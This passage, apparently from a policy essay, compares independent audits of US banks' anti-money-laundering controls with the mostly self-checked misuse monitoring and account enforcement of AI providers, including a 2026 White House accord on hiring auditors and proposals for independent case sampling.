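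They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious guesses make a developer less likely to underestimate the risk, but overly cautious ones would needlessly restrict a useful product. The model doesn't count harm to innocent customers, so a developer could lower its estimated risk by banning people on weaker evidence. It should therefore publish its wrongful-ban rate alongside the estimate.

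### Who checks the results

US law requires banks to have their anti-money-laundering controls tested independently. The bank's audit department or an outside firm can do this, but not the staff who run the controls. Government examiners then review the programme and can look at individual case files. Serious failures can lead to fines, limits on the bank's growth or prosecution.

These checks can uncover failures that a count of reports would not show. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. US prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring during that time, but this didn't make the bank fix the problem.

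| | US banks | AI providers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the controls | Internal auditors or outside firms, independent of the staff who run them | Mostly the provider's staff and testers it invites |
| Who sets the standard | Lawmakers and regulators | Mostly the provider |
| Who can inspect individual cases | Government examiners | No regular outside examiner in the US |
| What a failed test can lead to | Orders, fines or prosecution | Usually whatever the provider decides |

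Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that the company's enforcement team regularly audits its classifiers and that human reviewers check its automated systems. This is useful quality control, but a bank couldn't count it as independent testing, because the enforcement team is checking its own tools.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised more oversight in an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The controls must address cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so an audit could cover some misuse monitoring. Mascellino's summary doesn't mention bans, appeals or fraud. An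 auditor could therefore approve a provider's monitors without checking what happens to the accounts they flag.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

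Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and limiting the audit to the parts that work well, while another could keep it by paying for a much harder test. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is still a good one.

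An auditor of account enforcement should be able to choose its own cases rather than rely on the provider's selection. It could sample banned and unflagged accounts, check the dates in the logs, and run planted accounts that the enforcement team doesn't know about. To protect customers' privacy, it could do this on the provider's systems and take away only the totals.
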